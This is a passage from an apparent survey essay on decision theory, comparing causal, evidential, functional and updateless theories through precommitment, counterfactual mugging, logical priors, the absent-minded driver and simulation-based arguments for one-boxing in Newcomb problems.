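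1. If she takes infinitely many of the other pieces, she will have to leave whether or not she takes this one, so she may as well have it.
2. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she will stay in the Garden whether or not she takes this one, so again she may as well have it.
3. She is therefore better off taking it.

The same reasoning applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and ends with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing everything. She could foresee this from the start, and no predictor is involved, so the conflict is between a good plan and the acts that make it up.

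If Eve could choose all her pieces at once, she could pick some large finite number and do well, although no number would be best because one more piece is always better. She would also do well if she could bind herself at the start to stop after a million pieces. Merely intending to stop doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece, she will be better off taking it.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself and her choices don't influence one another, she is rationally required to get herself expelled. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Each gives the best advice about that piece, but following all their advice ruins her. They conclude that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

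*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that a swindler could exploit agents like Eve with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

Meacham discusses a finite case, which avoids the objection that real choices, unlike Eve's, don't come in infinite series. It is a version of Death in Damascus that he credits to Reed Richter. A man starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from either, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so CDT recommends turning round. He wanders about unhappily for four extra hours before going to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a destination, he would walk straight there.

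Meacham calls the excuse the Binding Principle. On this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because Eve would have new options if she could bind herself, and so would face a different problem. How well she would do in that problem doesn't justify the advice she gets in this one.

He compares the principle to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. If the man could choose a city by tossing a coin that Death can't foresee, his chance of survival would rise to 50 per cent and his choice would no longer be unstable. But a man without such a coin still needs advice. Meacham agrees that we couldn't blame CDT for Eve's expulsion if every theory led to it, but other theories avoid it, including one of his own, on which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

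The Binding Principle would also help EDT more than CDT. Followers of EDT do badly in transparent Newcomb only if they can't bind themselves before they look, so under the principle their losses are excused. The same isn't true of a causal decision theorist born after the prediction was made, because binding can't help him.

Meacham's argument is convincing, but its conclusion is limited. Eve's expulsion counts against CDT, whatever she could have done with more options. He doesn't claim that this is decisive, and he allows that a standard theory might still be the most plausible overall.

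### Paying for what FDT agents do for free

Defenders of FDT use precommitment to argue against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. In transparent Newcomb, Carl would pay up to $979,010 for a contract that forced him to leave the $1,000, while Fiona leaves it without one. Yudkowsky and Soares call relying on such commitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", because an agent needs foresight to make them and may have to spend resources doing so.

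They also use binding to answer people who think one-boxing is as irrational as giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose we offer Carl two contracts. One binds him to take one box in Newcomb's problem, starting before the prediction. The other binds him not to smoke, starting before any cancer spreads. He would sign the first, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it wouldn't protect him from cancer. So even a causal decision theorist must admit that a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that can matter to a decision.

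The argument from precommitment restates the bridge principle, so Meacham's reasoning counts against it too. If Carl faces a different problem when he can bind himself, then what he would choose there doesn't settle what he should do when he faces a full box and has no contract. Fiona can reply that he wants the contract only because it would make him predictably do what she does anyway. Carl agrees, but becoming predictable can help him only before the prediction is made.

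If Carl could rewrite his own decision procedure, he could avoid paying for contracts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT would recommend this for future dilemmas but not for those already under way. Suppose a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time examines Carl on Monday and fills an opaque box according to its prediction. Carl rewrites his decision procedure on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a second, equally accurate predictor examines him and fills another opaque box. On Thursday he faces both problems, each with its own $1,000 in a transparent box.

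| When the predictor examined the agent | Carl, rewritten on Tuesday | Fiona |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 | Takes one box, averages $990,000 |
| Wednesday | Takes one box, averages $990,000 | Takes one box, averages $990,000 |

When Carl rewrites himself on Tuesday, he can still influence Wednesday's prediction, so he makes himself a one-boxer for that problem. He can't influence Monday's prediction, and one-boxing there would only lose him $1,000, so he remains a two-boxer for that problem. If Monday's predictor foresaw the whole rewrite, she also foresaw that he would take both of her boxes. Carl therefore still doesn't decide the way Fiona does, because his choices depend on when the predictor examined him.

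### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026) offers a way to keep FDT's advice without the bridge principle. Schmied suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He invites readers to make a "great commitment" straight away, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will pay the driver, refuse to pay blackmailers and take Left on seeing the bomb. She doesn't have to believe that burning to death is rational, or that her choice influences the past.

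This is close to Parfit's position that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves in this way. His example is that telling yourself to get up early can be enough to get you out of bed, even if you don't feel like it in the morning.

He says the great commitment is good by definition. But by CDT's standard, it has the same limit as Carl's rewriting. If you make it today and then meet a predictor who examined you yesterday, keeping it will cost you money and gain you nothing. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. This reply is sensible in practice, but the disputed cases are about agents whom somebody has predicted accurately.

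The scope of the commitment is also unclear. One reader wondered whether they had committed to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split the money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. If both players have made that commitment, neither gets anything. Schmied regards working out what the commitment covers as the research programme of commitment theory.

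A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei objects that the proposal gives up the word "rational". Wei thinks winning the argument about what the word means matters more than making FDT's advice palatable. According to Wei, we shouldn't concede that we ought to make ourselves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that he means the proposal mainly to start conversations and doesn't think it ultimately works. He also suggests that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Wei worries that the compromise would leave people with a more confused concept of rationality in the long run.

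The dispute is more than verbal if the commitment can fail. An agent who has bound herself completely has no decision to make when she sees the bomb. But if she can still take Right, she needs a reason not to, and Schmied's reason is loyalty to her past self. Levy considers a similar idea in the toxin puzzle, that an intention is a promise to oneself. He rejects it because the past self wanted the million and already has it, so breaking the promise hurts nobody. In Bomb, the past self wanted to avoid paying $100 and was willing to run a tiny risk of burning to death. By the time the agent sees the bomb, she can save the $100 only by dying, and paying it would wrong nobody.

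## Which earlier standpoint should count?

Schmied's reason for taking Left in Bomb is loyalty to one's past self. But the agent believed different things at different times, so the policy that looked best on Monday may not have looked best on Tuesday. Ex ante evaluation has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which of the many moments before the observation should count.

We could choose the moment just before the observation, or the moment the predictor made her forecast. We could go back to the agent's first credences, the degrees of belief she started life with. Or we could follow Demski and use whatever prior comes with the decision problem.

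### A tip about the coin

The best act can differ between these standpoints. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin at noon. At one o'clock a friend who glimpsed the coin tells the agent how it landed, and the friend is right 99.5 per cent of the time. At two o'clock Omega shows the agent the coin. If it landed tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after hearing "tails" from her friend and then seeing tails. In fact the friend says "tails", and the coin landed tails.

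| When we evaluate a policy of paying | Probability of heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the friend speaks | 0.5 | $4,950.25 |
| After the friend says "tails", before she sees the coin | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| After she sees the coin | 0 | −$100 |

Refusing is worth nothing in every row. (The first figure is 25 cents higher than in the usual game because her policy doesn't require her to pay if the friend mistakenly says "heads".) The first two rows both evaluate the policy before she sees the coin, but she should pay according to the first and refuse according to the second. The same conflict arises with any friend who is right more than about 99.01 per cent of the time.

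Using the moment of the forecast gives an odd result here. She should pay if Omega predicts her response at half past twelve, but refuse if it does so at half past one. Yet the timing makes no difference to her payoffs, as long as Omega predicts equally well at both times.

Stipulating a prior removes the ambiguity, but only because whoever poses the problem has already chosen the standpoint. They could start the problem at noon or just after the friend has spoken, so two people who disagree about whether to pay can each say that the other has described the wrong problem.

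### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham, who rejects the excuse that CDT fails only agents who can't bind themselves, proposes an alternative that uses the agent's initial credences. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy is a rule that picks an act for every decision problem she might face. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(*w* : S) × iu(*w*),

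where the sum runs over all the ways *w* that the world might be. The term iu(*w*) is how much she initially valued *w*, and ic(*w* : S) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows S. She should find a strategy with the highest total and do what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. Her current beliefs are part of that problem, so she still responds to what she has learned.

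The theory has two versions, based on different interpretations of the supposition. The evidential version uses the ordinary conditional probability of *w* given that she follows S. The causal version uses the probability that *w* would come about if she followed S. Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, neither version requires her to have made a plan.

Meacham sees three ways to understand an agent's "initial" credences. Taken literally, they are the credences she started life with, but he finds this choice arbitrary, since one could equally well pick her last ones. He prefers her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that we use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

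The choice between first credences and ur-priors can matter. Meacham imagines someone whose first credences already include what is in the boxes in transparent Newcomb. She never expected to gain by leaving the $1,000, so she would take both boxes even under the evidential version. If she instead used ur-priors, which don't include what is in the boxes, she would leave the $1,000 under the same version.

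Meacham reports that several people asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable given her initial credences rather than her current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility given her current credences, the question assumes the standard theory. He thinks we are justified in accepting a cohesive theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct.

This answers the charge that the theory is confused, but it makes the choice of standpoint depend on intuitions about cases. Meacham admits that some of these intuitions count against his theory. In one case, an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she didn't drink, but she expects to give in if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory implies that she should go.

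### Choosing by policy without FDT

An agent can choose by policy without accepting FDT, by following cohesive decision theory or an updateless form of CDT or EDT. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish evidential, causal and functional theories by how they calculate expected utility. An evidential theory conditions on the policy, a causal theory intervenes on it in a causal model, and a functional theory intervenes on it in a model that also includes logical connections.

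Two versions of transparent Newcomb distinguish the three updateless theories. In both, the predictor fills box B before the agent is born. In the first, the predictor uses the agent's DNA to simulate how she will reason on seeing a full box. In the second, the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among people who would leave the $1,000 but plays no part in their reasoning. Both methods are right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent can't tell whether she has the gene. She now sees that box B is full.

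| Theory | The predictor simulates her reasoning | The predictor checks for a gene |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| Updateless CDT | Take both | Take both |
| FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Take both |

For a follower of updateless EDT, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is equally good evidence of a full box in both versions. A follower of updateless CDT takes both because no policy she adopts after her birth can affect what the predictor did. Moving her standpoint further back doesn't change this, because it takes away her knowledge of what is in the box without giving her any influence over it. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 only if the prediction depends on the output of her decision function.

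FDT therefore needs a premise about dependence as well as an early standpoint. Its defenders must show that a prediction can depend on an agent's reasoning even if she doesn't cause it, and that correlation with her choice is not enough for dependence. The first claim separates FDT from updateless CDT, and the second separates it from updateless EDT. The twin prisoner's dilemma also separates updateless CDT from FDT and updateless EDT, and the choice of standpoint makes no difference in that case.

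The case against updateless EDT is not well developed. In a discussion of *Smoking lesion steelman*, a post that tries to strengthen the best-known objection to EDT, one participant says nobody has adequately established that updateless CDT is better than updateless EDT. Another agrees, and has no counterexample that works without an obviously badly designed agent. Schmied thinks his "great commitment" works with EDT, and that choosing between EDT and CDT is a separate issue from whether to keep commitments.

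### A digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov's sequel to his original post, replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid if it were even.

Someone who has never calculated the digit might reasonably think it equally likely to be odd or even. By that prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. But the digit could never have been odd, and anyone who had done the calculation would have known this. If *h* is the prior probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

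$10,000*h* − $100(1 − *h*),

which is positive only if *h* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Whether she should pay thus depends on whether her standpoint is ignorant enough to give a mathematical impossibility at least that much probability.

One reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega's question were whether zero is even. Few people have ever been unsure about that, so the prior would have to belong to someone who knew almost no arithmetic. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been otherwise. His example shows that ignorance feels much the same in both cases, but not how much ignorance to assume.

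The game also needs a more careful description than the coin game. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. It could tell a simulation of her that the digit is even and see whether the simulation pays. But suppose she always checks the digit herself. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later post on the same puzzle, objects that it is then unclear what she would have done after verifying something false, since a correct check would have shown the digit was odd.

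The post gives an argument for paying even when the answer is obvious. A program that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. Omega will play the game with the successor, and the original program will receive the winnings or bear the loss. Deciding whether the successor will pay therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The original program accepts the bet by writing a successor that pays, even though the successor can see that the digit is even as easily as we see that 2 + 2 = 4.

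*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) discusses the same conflict between a "stupid" agent that should pay and a "smart" one that should refuse. It proposes that the successor use a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, and so treat some mathematical facts as uncertain even when it could calculate them. If offered an ordinary bet on the digit, the successor should still calculate the digit before betting, which is also the best policy under an ignorant prior.

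But a reader of the earlier post points out that if the question had been as simple as whether 1 = 1, the first program would have computed the answer and written a successor that refuses. The successor's choice therefore depends on how much arithmetic the first program could do, which seems a strange thing for rationality to depend on.

### The cost of an ignorant prior

Going back further makes the agent's prior less likely to reflect facts about her later life, but also more likely to be wrong. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless theorists disagree about how far back to go. The strongest version of updatelessness counts commitments the agent would have made before she existed, when she could have known only what pure reason can establish. If she is also updateless about mathematics, she might follow a bad strategy forever because she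 was once wrong about a calculation.

The post suggests that the agent use EDT to choose policies based on everything she knows now. She would then prepare for predictors she expects to meet, but she wouldn't honour commitments that only a more ignorant version of her would have made. This would protect her from many bad priors. But she wouldn't pay Omega after tails unless she had adopted a policy of paying beforehand.

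Demski, who proposed judging policies by the prior of the decision problem, has doubts about keeping one prior forever. *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. The prior probability of heads stays at one half, so a follower of UDT always pays. After 100 weeks she has lost $10,000, although she has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

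In his second example, the lizards of Lizard World reward people for having a policy of updating on what they observe. Suppose the reward is $1 million, and an agent's prior gives a 1 per cent probability to living there and 99 per cent to living on Earth and playing Omega's game once. A policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, while a policy of updating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. She should therefore refuse to pay Omega, even if she has long known that she lives on Earth.

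An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior will include many of these lizards. One reader replied that other imaginary creatures would reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything would cancel.

Demski considers letting the standpoint move forward slowly. At each moment the agent would use the beliefs she held some time ago, and that earlier time would also advance without limit. She would eventually stop paying over the old coin toss, but she could still pay over a new one if her standpoint were earlier than that toss. Demski offers this to show the conflict between learning and being updateless, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it. The idea leaves open how far behind the standpoint should be, which determines when she stops paying.

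### When a new possibility comes to mind

An agent may also have overlooked a possibility when she formed her prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a way to correct this without updating on everything. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of an important possibility.

The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). One driver, a predictor, moves first after perfectly predicting how the other, Alice, will respond. If the predictor swerves and Alice dares, she gets 0. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does, so the best policy by her prior is always to dare.

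Alice then sees the predictor dare. It occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare no matter what. A "closed-minded" agent would ignore this thought and crash. An "open-minded" agent asks what probability *c* she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them. Always daring is worth −10*c*, and swerving in response to a dare is worth −1. If she decides that *c* should have been one half, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

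This differs from updating on the evidence. Suppose she decides that *c* should have been 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so under open-mindedness she should keep going. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she is certain to crash. Open-mindedness corrects an omission from her prior, but a follower of the theory can still end up in the same position as the agent who sees the bomb in Left.

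It also gives a normal predictor a way to exploit Alice. He can dare, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy can be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation, and they prefer the optimal policy. When a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they answered that Alice loses no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

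Alice constructs that prior now, using possibilities she has only just considered, so it isn't one she held at any earlier time. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles she should use to assign the probabilities. Schmied (2026) reads the proposal as an attempt to free agents from uninformed commitments and thinks it probably doesn't work. Alice can use Macé and colleagues' formula with expected utilities calculated by either EDT or FDT, so accepting open-mindedness doesn't settle the choice between them.

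### Soto's criticism

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that no rule for choosing which information to act on works for all agents regardless of their priors. Acting on new information helps an agent respond to her situation, but it can also let other people manipulate her. An updateless agent has to use her prior to weigh these effects, so agents with different priors may reach different conclusions.

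Suppose two drivers play Chicken without a predictor. A driver who swerves gets −1 whatever the other does, while a driver who dares gets 0 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash. Each thinks the other is 95 per cent likely to swerve, and each must choose a policy before learning anything more. Daring has an expected value of 0.05 × −10 = −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving. So both commit to daring, and they crash, although each chose the best policy given her own prior.

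Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because she can learn anything and then respond as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees but objects that her past self may have wanted the wrong response, and that two agents' past selves may have wanted incompatible responses. He accepts that being updateless is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value according to a given prior, but he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments.

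One reader suggested a compromise in which agents update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay Omega when it uses a coin but refuse when it uses a digit of pi, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepts that she would lose some money in games about mathematical facts. Soto objects that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents may still gain by committing themselves before they calculate. A functional decision theorist would also need an exception for her own decision function, because its output is a mathematical fact too, and she chooses by supposing different outputs in turn, even though only one is mathematically possible.

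## Can reasoning after the observation recover the best policy?

An updateless agent has to decide which of her earlier beliefs to act on. She could avoid that decision if careful reasoning from her current beliefs led her to the best policy. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it often would, because an agent in these problems shouldn't be sure where she is, or even whether she is real. The idea is easiest to test on a problem with no predictor.

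### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning her trip home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to her. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she drives past both, she will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

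Suppose first that she can't randomise. Exiting whenever she reaches a junction gets her 0 and always continuing gets her 1, so she plans to continue. When she reaches a junction, she thinks she is equally likely to be at either one, since her plan takes her through both. Exiting now is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 she gets by continuing. She now has a reason to abandon her plan, even though she wants the same things and has learned nothing, since she knew in the bar that she would reach a junction. If she infers that she would also have exited at any earlier junction, she must be at the first one, where she should continue. But if she would continue at every junction, she is again equally likely to be at either, and exiting again looks better.

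She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability *p* at each junction, her plan is worth

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. But she may still want to change it at a junction. Under this plan she always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so she should think there is a 3/5 chance that she is at the first. If she can choose a new *p* for this junction and any later one, its value is

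0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1/3. She now wants to exit twice as often as she planned. The only plan she would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and from the bar that is worth only about 1.19, less than tossing a fair coin at each junction.

The conflict disappears if she reconsiders only what to do at this junction and assumes that she will follow her plan at the other. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues from the first junction, she has a one-third chance of exiting at the second and getting 4, and a two-thirds chance of continuing and getting 1, for an average of 2. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 too, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test.

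Other economists disagreed about whether it was the right test. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry thought it was the only correct one, since a driver can only decide what happens at the junction where she is. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious why she should treat a change of mind as a single exception, when she will reason in identical circumstances at the next junction. Their critics mostly agreed that she should exit one time in three, but reached that answer from different assumptions. Itzhak Gilboa split the driver into two agents who take each other's behaviour as given, while Joseph Halpern had her reconsider only at the first junction.

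### Two pairings that support the best plan

The driver has to work out how likely she is to be at each junction and what her choice at this one implies about her choice at the other, and her two answers have to be consistent with each other.

The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard illustration of the first question. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halvers" say 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because on average one in three wakings follows heads.

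In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study CDT paired with a general form of thirding, and EDT paired with a form of halving. Under this form of thirding, the agent's credence in being at a place is proportional to how often she expects to be there. Under the form of halving, she gives each complete route that passes through a place like this one its prior probability. An agent who follows CDT holds her behaviour at the other junction fixed, while one who follows EDT takes whatever she does here as evidence that she does the same there.

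The table shows what the driver concludes at a junction if she planned to continue with probability 2/3. Under CDT with halving, she divides each route's probability equally among its junctions.

| Theory | Belief rule | Her conclusion | Does she keep the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | Exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6 | Yes |
| EDT | Halving | Continuing with probability 2/3 is best | Yes |
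| CDT | Halving | Continuing is worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33 | No, she continues |
| EDT | Thirding | Continuing with probability 0.53 is best | No, she exits more often |

EDT with thirding goes wrong by double-counting. The driver gives extra weight to routes with two junctions because she is more likely to find herself on one, and then counts her choice at both junctions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts this kind of pairing anyway, though it acknowledges critics' further objection that such an agent will take a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

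CDT with halving has the opposite fault. Piccione and Rubinstein give a betting example that fits Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, somebody offers her a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A halver who considers only the current bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But on tails she accepts twice, so she loses an average of 45 cents per toss. A halver who follows EDT realises that accepting now means accepting every time, and refuses. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

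### A plan can pass without being the best

The best plan always passes the test that combines EDT with halving, and any plan that passes that test also passes the one that combines CDT with thirding. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They show with a small game that neither implication holds in reverse, so a plan can pass either test without being the best.

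The player chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she faces the same choice again without remembering the first. Later she may have to choose X or Y, and she can distinguish that choice from the others. L followed by R and X has a payoff of 5, R followed by Y has a payoff of 1, and every other route has a payoff of 0.

| Plan | Value beforehand | Passes EDT with halving? | Passes CDT with thirding? |
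|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between L and R, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C, then X | 0 | No | Yes |

A player who always chooses C can't gain by departing from her plan once, because she needs both an L and an R to win the 5. A follower of CDT therefore stays with a plan that is worth nothing. A follower of EDT sees that she could toss a coin each time, and switches. But EDT doesn't help the player who chooses R and then Y, because she would have to change her behaviour at both kinds of choice to do better, and either change alone makes things worse. The version of FDT that varies one output at a time can get stuck in the same way.

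So an agent who already has the best plan can defend it by reasoning after the observation, but one who starts with a poor plan may never find a reason to change it. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which computer scientists know no fast general method. Plans that pass the causal test are more practical to look for because ordinary optimisation algorithms are well suited to finding them, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes.

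The causal test also gives an answer in some games where the ex ante approach gives none. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter forgets which side she has chosen. In this game, the players have no pair of plans that are each best against the other. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game has plans that pass a many-player version of Piccione and Rubinstein's test.

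### Carl might be the simulation

A predictor can put an agent in the driver's position by forecasting her choice with a detailed simulation of her facing the boxes. The simulated agent has the same thoughts as the real one, so an agent thinking about the boxes may not know whether she is real or simulated. *Outside the Box*, an article from FQXi, an institute that supports research on the foundations of physics, credits this idea to several people who arrived at it independently, including the computer scientists Radford Neal and Scott Aaronson.

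A causal decision theorist who thinks she may be in the predictor's simulation has a reason to take one box, because one-boxing in the simulation would cause the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

The same reasoning works when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor simulates Carl looking at a full box B, and fills the real box only if the simulation leaves the $1,000. Carl sees a full box and gives probability *c* to being the simulation. He cares only about how much money the real Carl gets. He expects the real Carl to leave the $1,000 if B is full and to take both boxes if it is empty.

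1. If he is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the real Carl to get $1,000,000, and taking both boxes causes him to get $1,000. Leaving it is worth $999,000 more.
2. If he is real, leaving the $1,000 costs him $1,000.
3. Leaving it is therefore better if $999,000*c* is greater than $1,000(1 − *c*), which is true if *c* is above 1 in 1,000.

If he instead expects the real Carl to take both boxes, the threshold is 1 in 1,001. If the predictor acts against the simulation's choice 1 per cent of the time, the threshold rises only to about 1 in 980.

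Thirding puts *c* far above these thresholds. If Carl would leave the $1,000, the simulation and the real Carl each see a full box once, so *c* is one half. If he would take both boxes, the real Carl finds box B empty and only the simulation sees it full. Carl should then conclude from the full box that he is the simulation. That gives him an excellent reason to leave the $1,000, so he can't stick to a plan of taking both.

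Reasoning after the observation can also recover the best policy in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent seeing tails. An agent who sees tails is then equally likely to be real or simulated, so paying is worth $4,950 to her, the same as before the toss.

In Bomb, however, causal reasoning can support either box if the simulation also sees the bomb, even though taking Left is the best policy beforehand. An agent who expects to take Right should think she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then risk burning to death to save $100, so she sticks with Right. An agent who expects to take Left knows that the real agent would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and sticks with Left.

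When Carl leaves the $1,000 for this reason, he is unsure whether the full box is real, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to him. His reasoning also differs from Fiona's. Cooper and colleagues point out that on the simulation approach, an agent influences either the prediction or the physical choice, but never both, whereas a functional decision theorist treats one output as determining both. If Carl knows he is real, he goes back to taking both boxes, while Fiona still leaves the $1,000.

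### Predictors who don't simulate

Aaronson proposed the simulation argument in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and the first commenter doubted that predicting someone requires emulating them completely. Perfect prediction arguably does. An agent could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in a childhood friend's name, so a predictor who is never wrong would seem to need all her memories. But a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time might need only her answers to a questionnaire.

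If Carl reasons as a thirder, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the predictor simulates him is enough reason to leave the $1,000, and in real life he could hardly rule out a chance that small. But a thought experiment can stipulate that the predictor doesn't simulate him, and then he no longer has this reason to leave the money.

Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to predictors of every kind. They imagine that a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to being simulated, and one-boxing is worth about $332,667 more to her than two-boxing. They also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody ran a simulation, because the prediction matches her behaviour exactly. This is harder to accept, because a forecast based on a questionnaire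 has no experiences that an agent could mistake for her own.

Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable self-locating beliefs always let the best policy pass the causal test if two conditions hold. Small changes in the agent's policy must have smooth effects on whatever depends on it, and the things that depend on it must randomise independently each time they act. The result fails if the effects can jump, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents who are at least 90 per cent likely to leave the $1,000. For some problems with jumps, the best policy fails the causal test under every reasonable rule for self-locating belief. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and gives no credence to being somewhere that nobody could be.

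Small differences in what the agents see can also defeat the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can look down and tell which twin she is, though the colour doesn't affect how either reasons. Their choices still match, but a follower of CDT no longer has the uncertainty that would lead her to cooperate.

### Knowing that one is real, and caring about who is

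Bentham's Bulldog objects that he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. Some readers replied that this amounts to denying that the predictor can predict him. If he can detect and act on a difference between himself and the simulation, the simulation will be a poor guide to what he does.

That reply is too quick, because an unconscious program could still produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I'll take both boxes" and so correctly predict that he will take both. He can therefore know that he is real even if the prediction is accurate. The readers can still say that a person who reasons this way will usually find box B empty, but that is the ex ante argument again. Without the stipulation, Bentham's Bulldog also has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that he isn't the simulation, which is a lot of confidence to place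 in a theory of consciousness.

His other objection is that decision theorists usually suppose the agent is self-interested, and a self-interested simulation gains nothing if somebody outside the computer becomes a millionaire. The calculation for Carl assumed that even a simulated Carl wants the real one to be rich. One reader answered that he does care about the version of himself outside the simulation, and that he thinks such selfishness is irrational. He may well care, but an argument about rational choice in general can't assume that every agent does.

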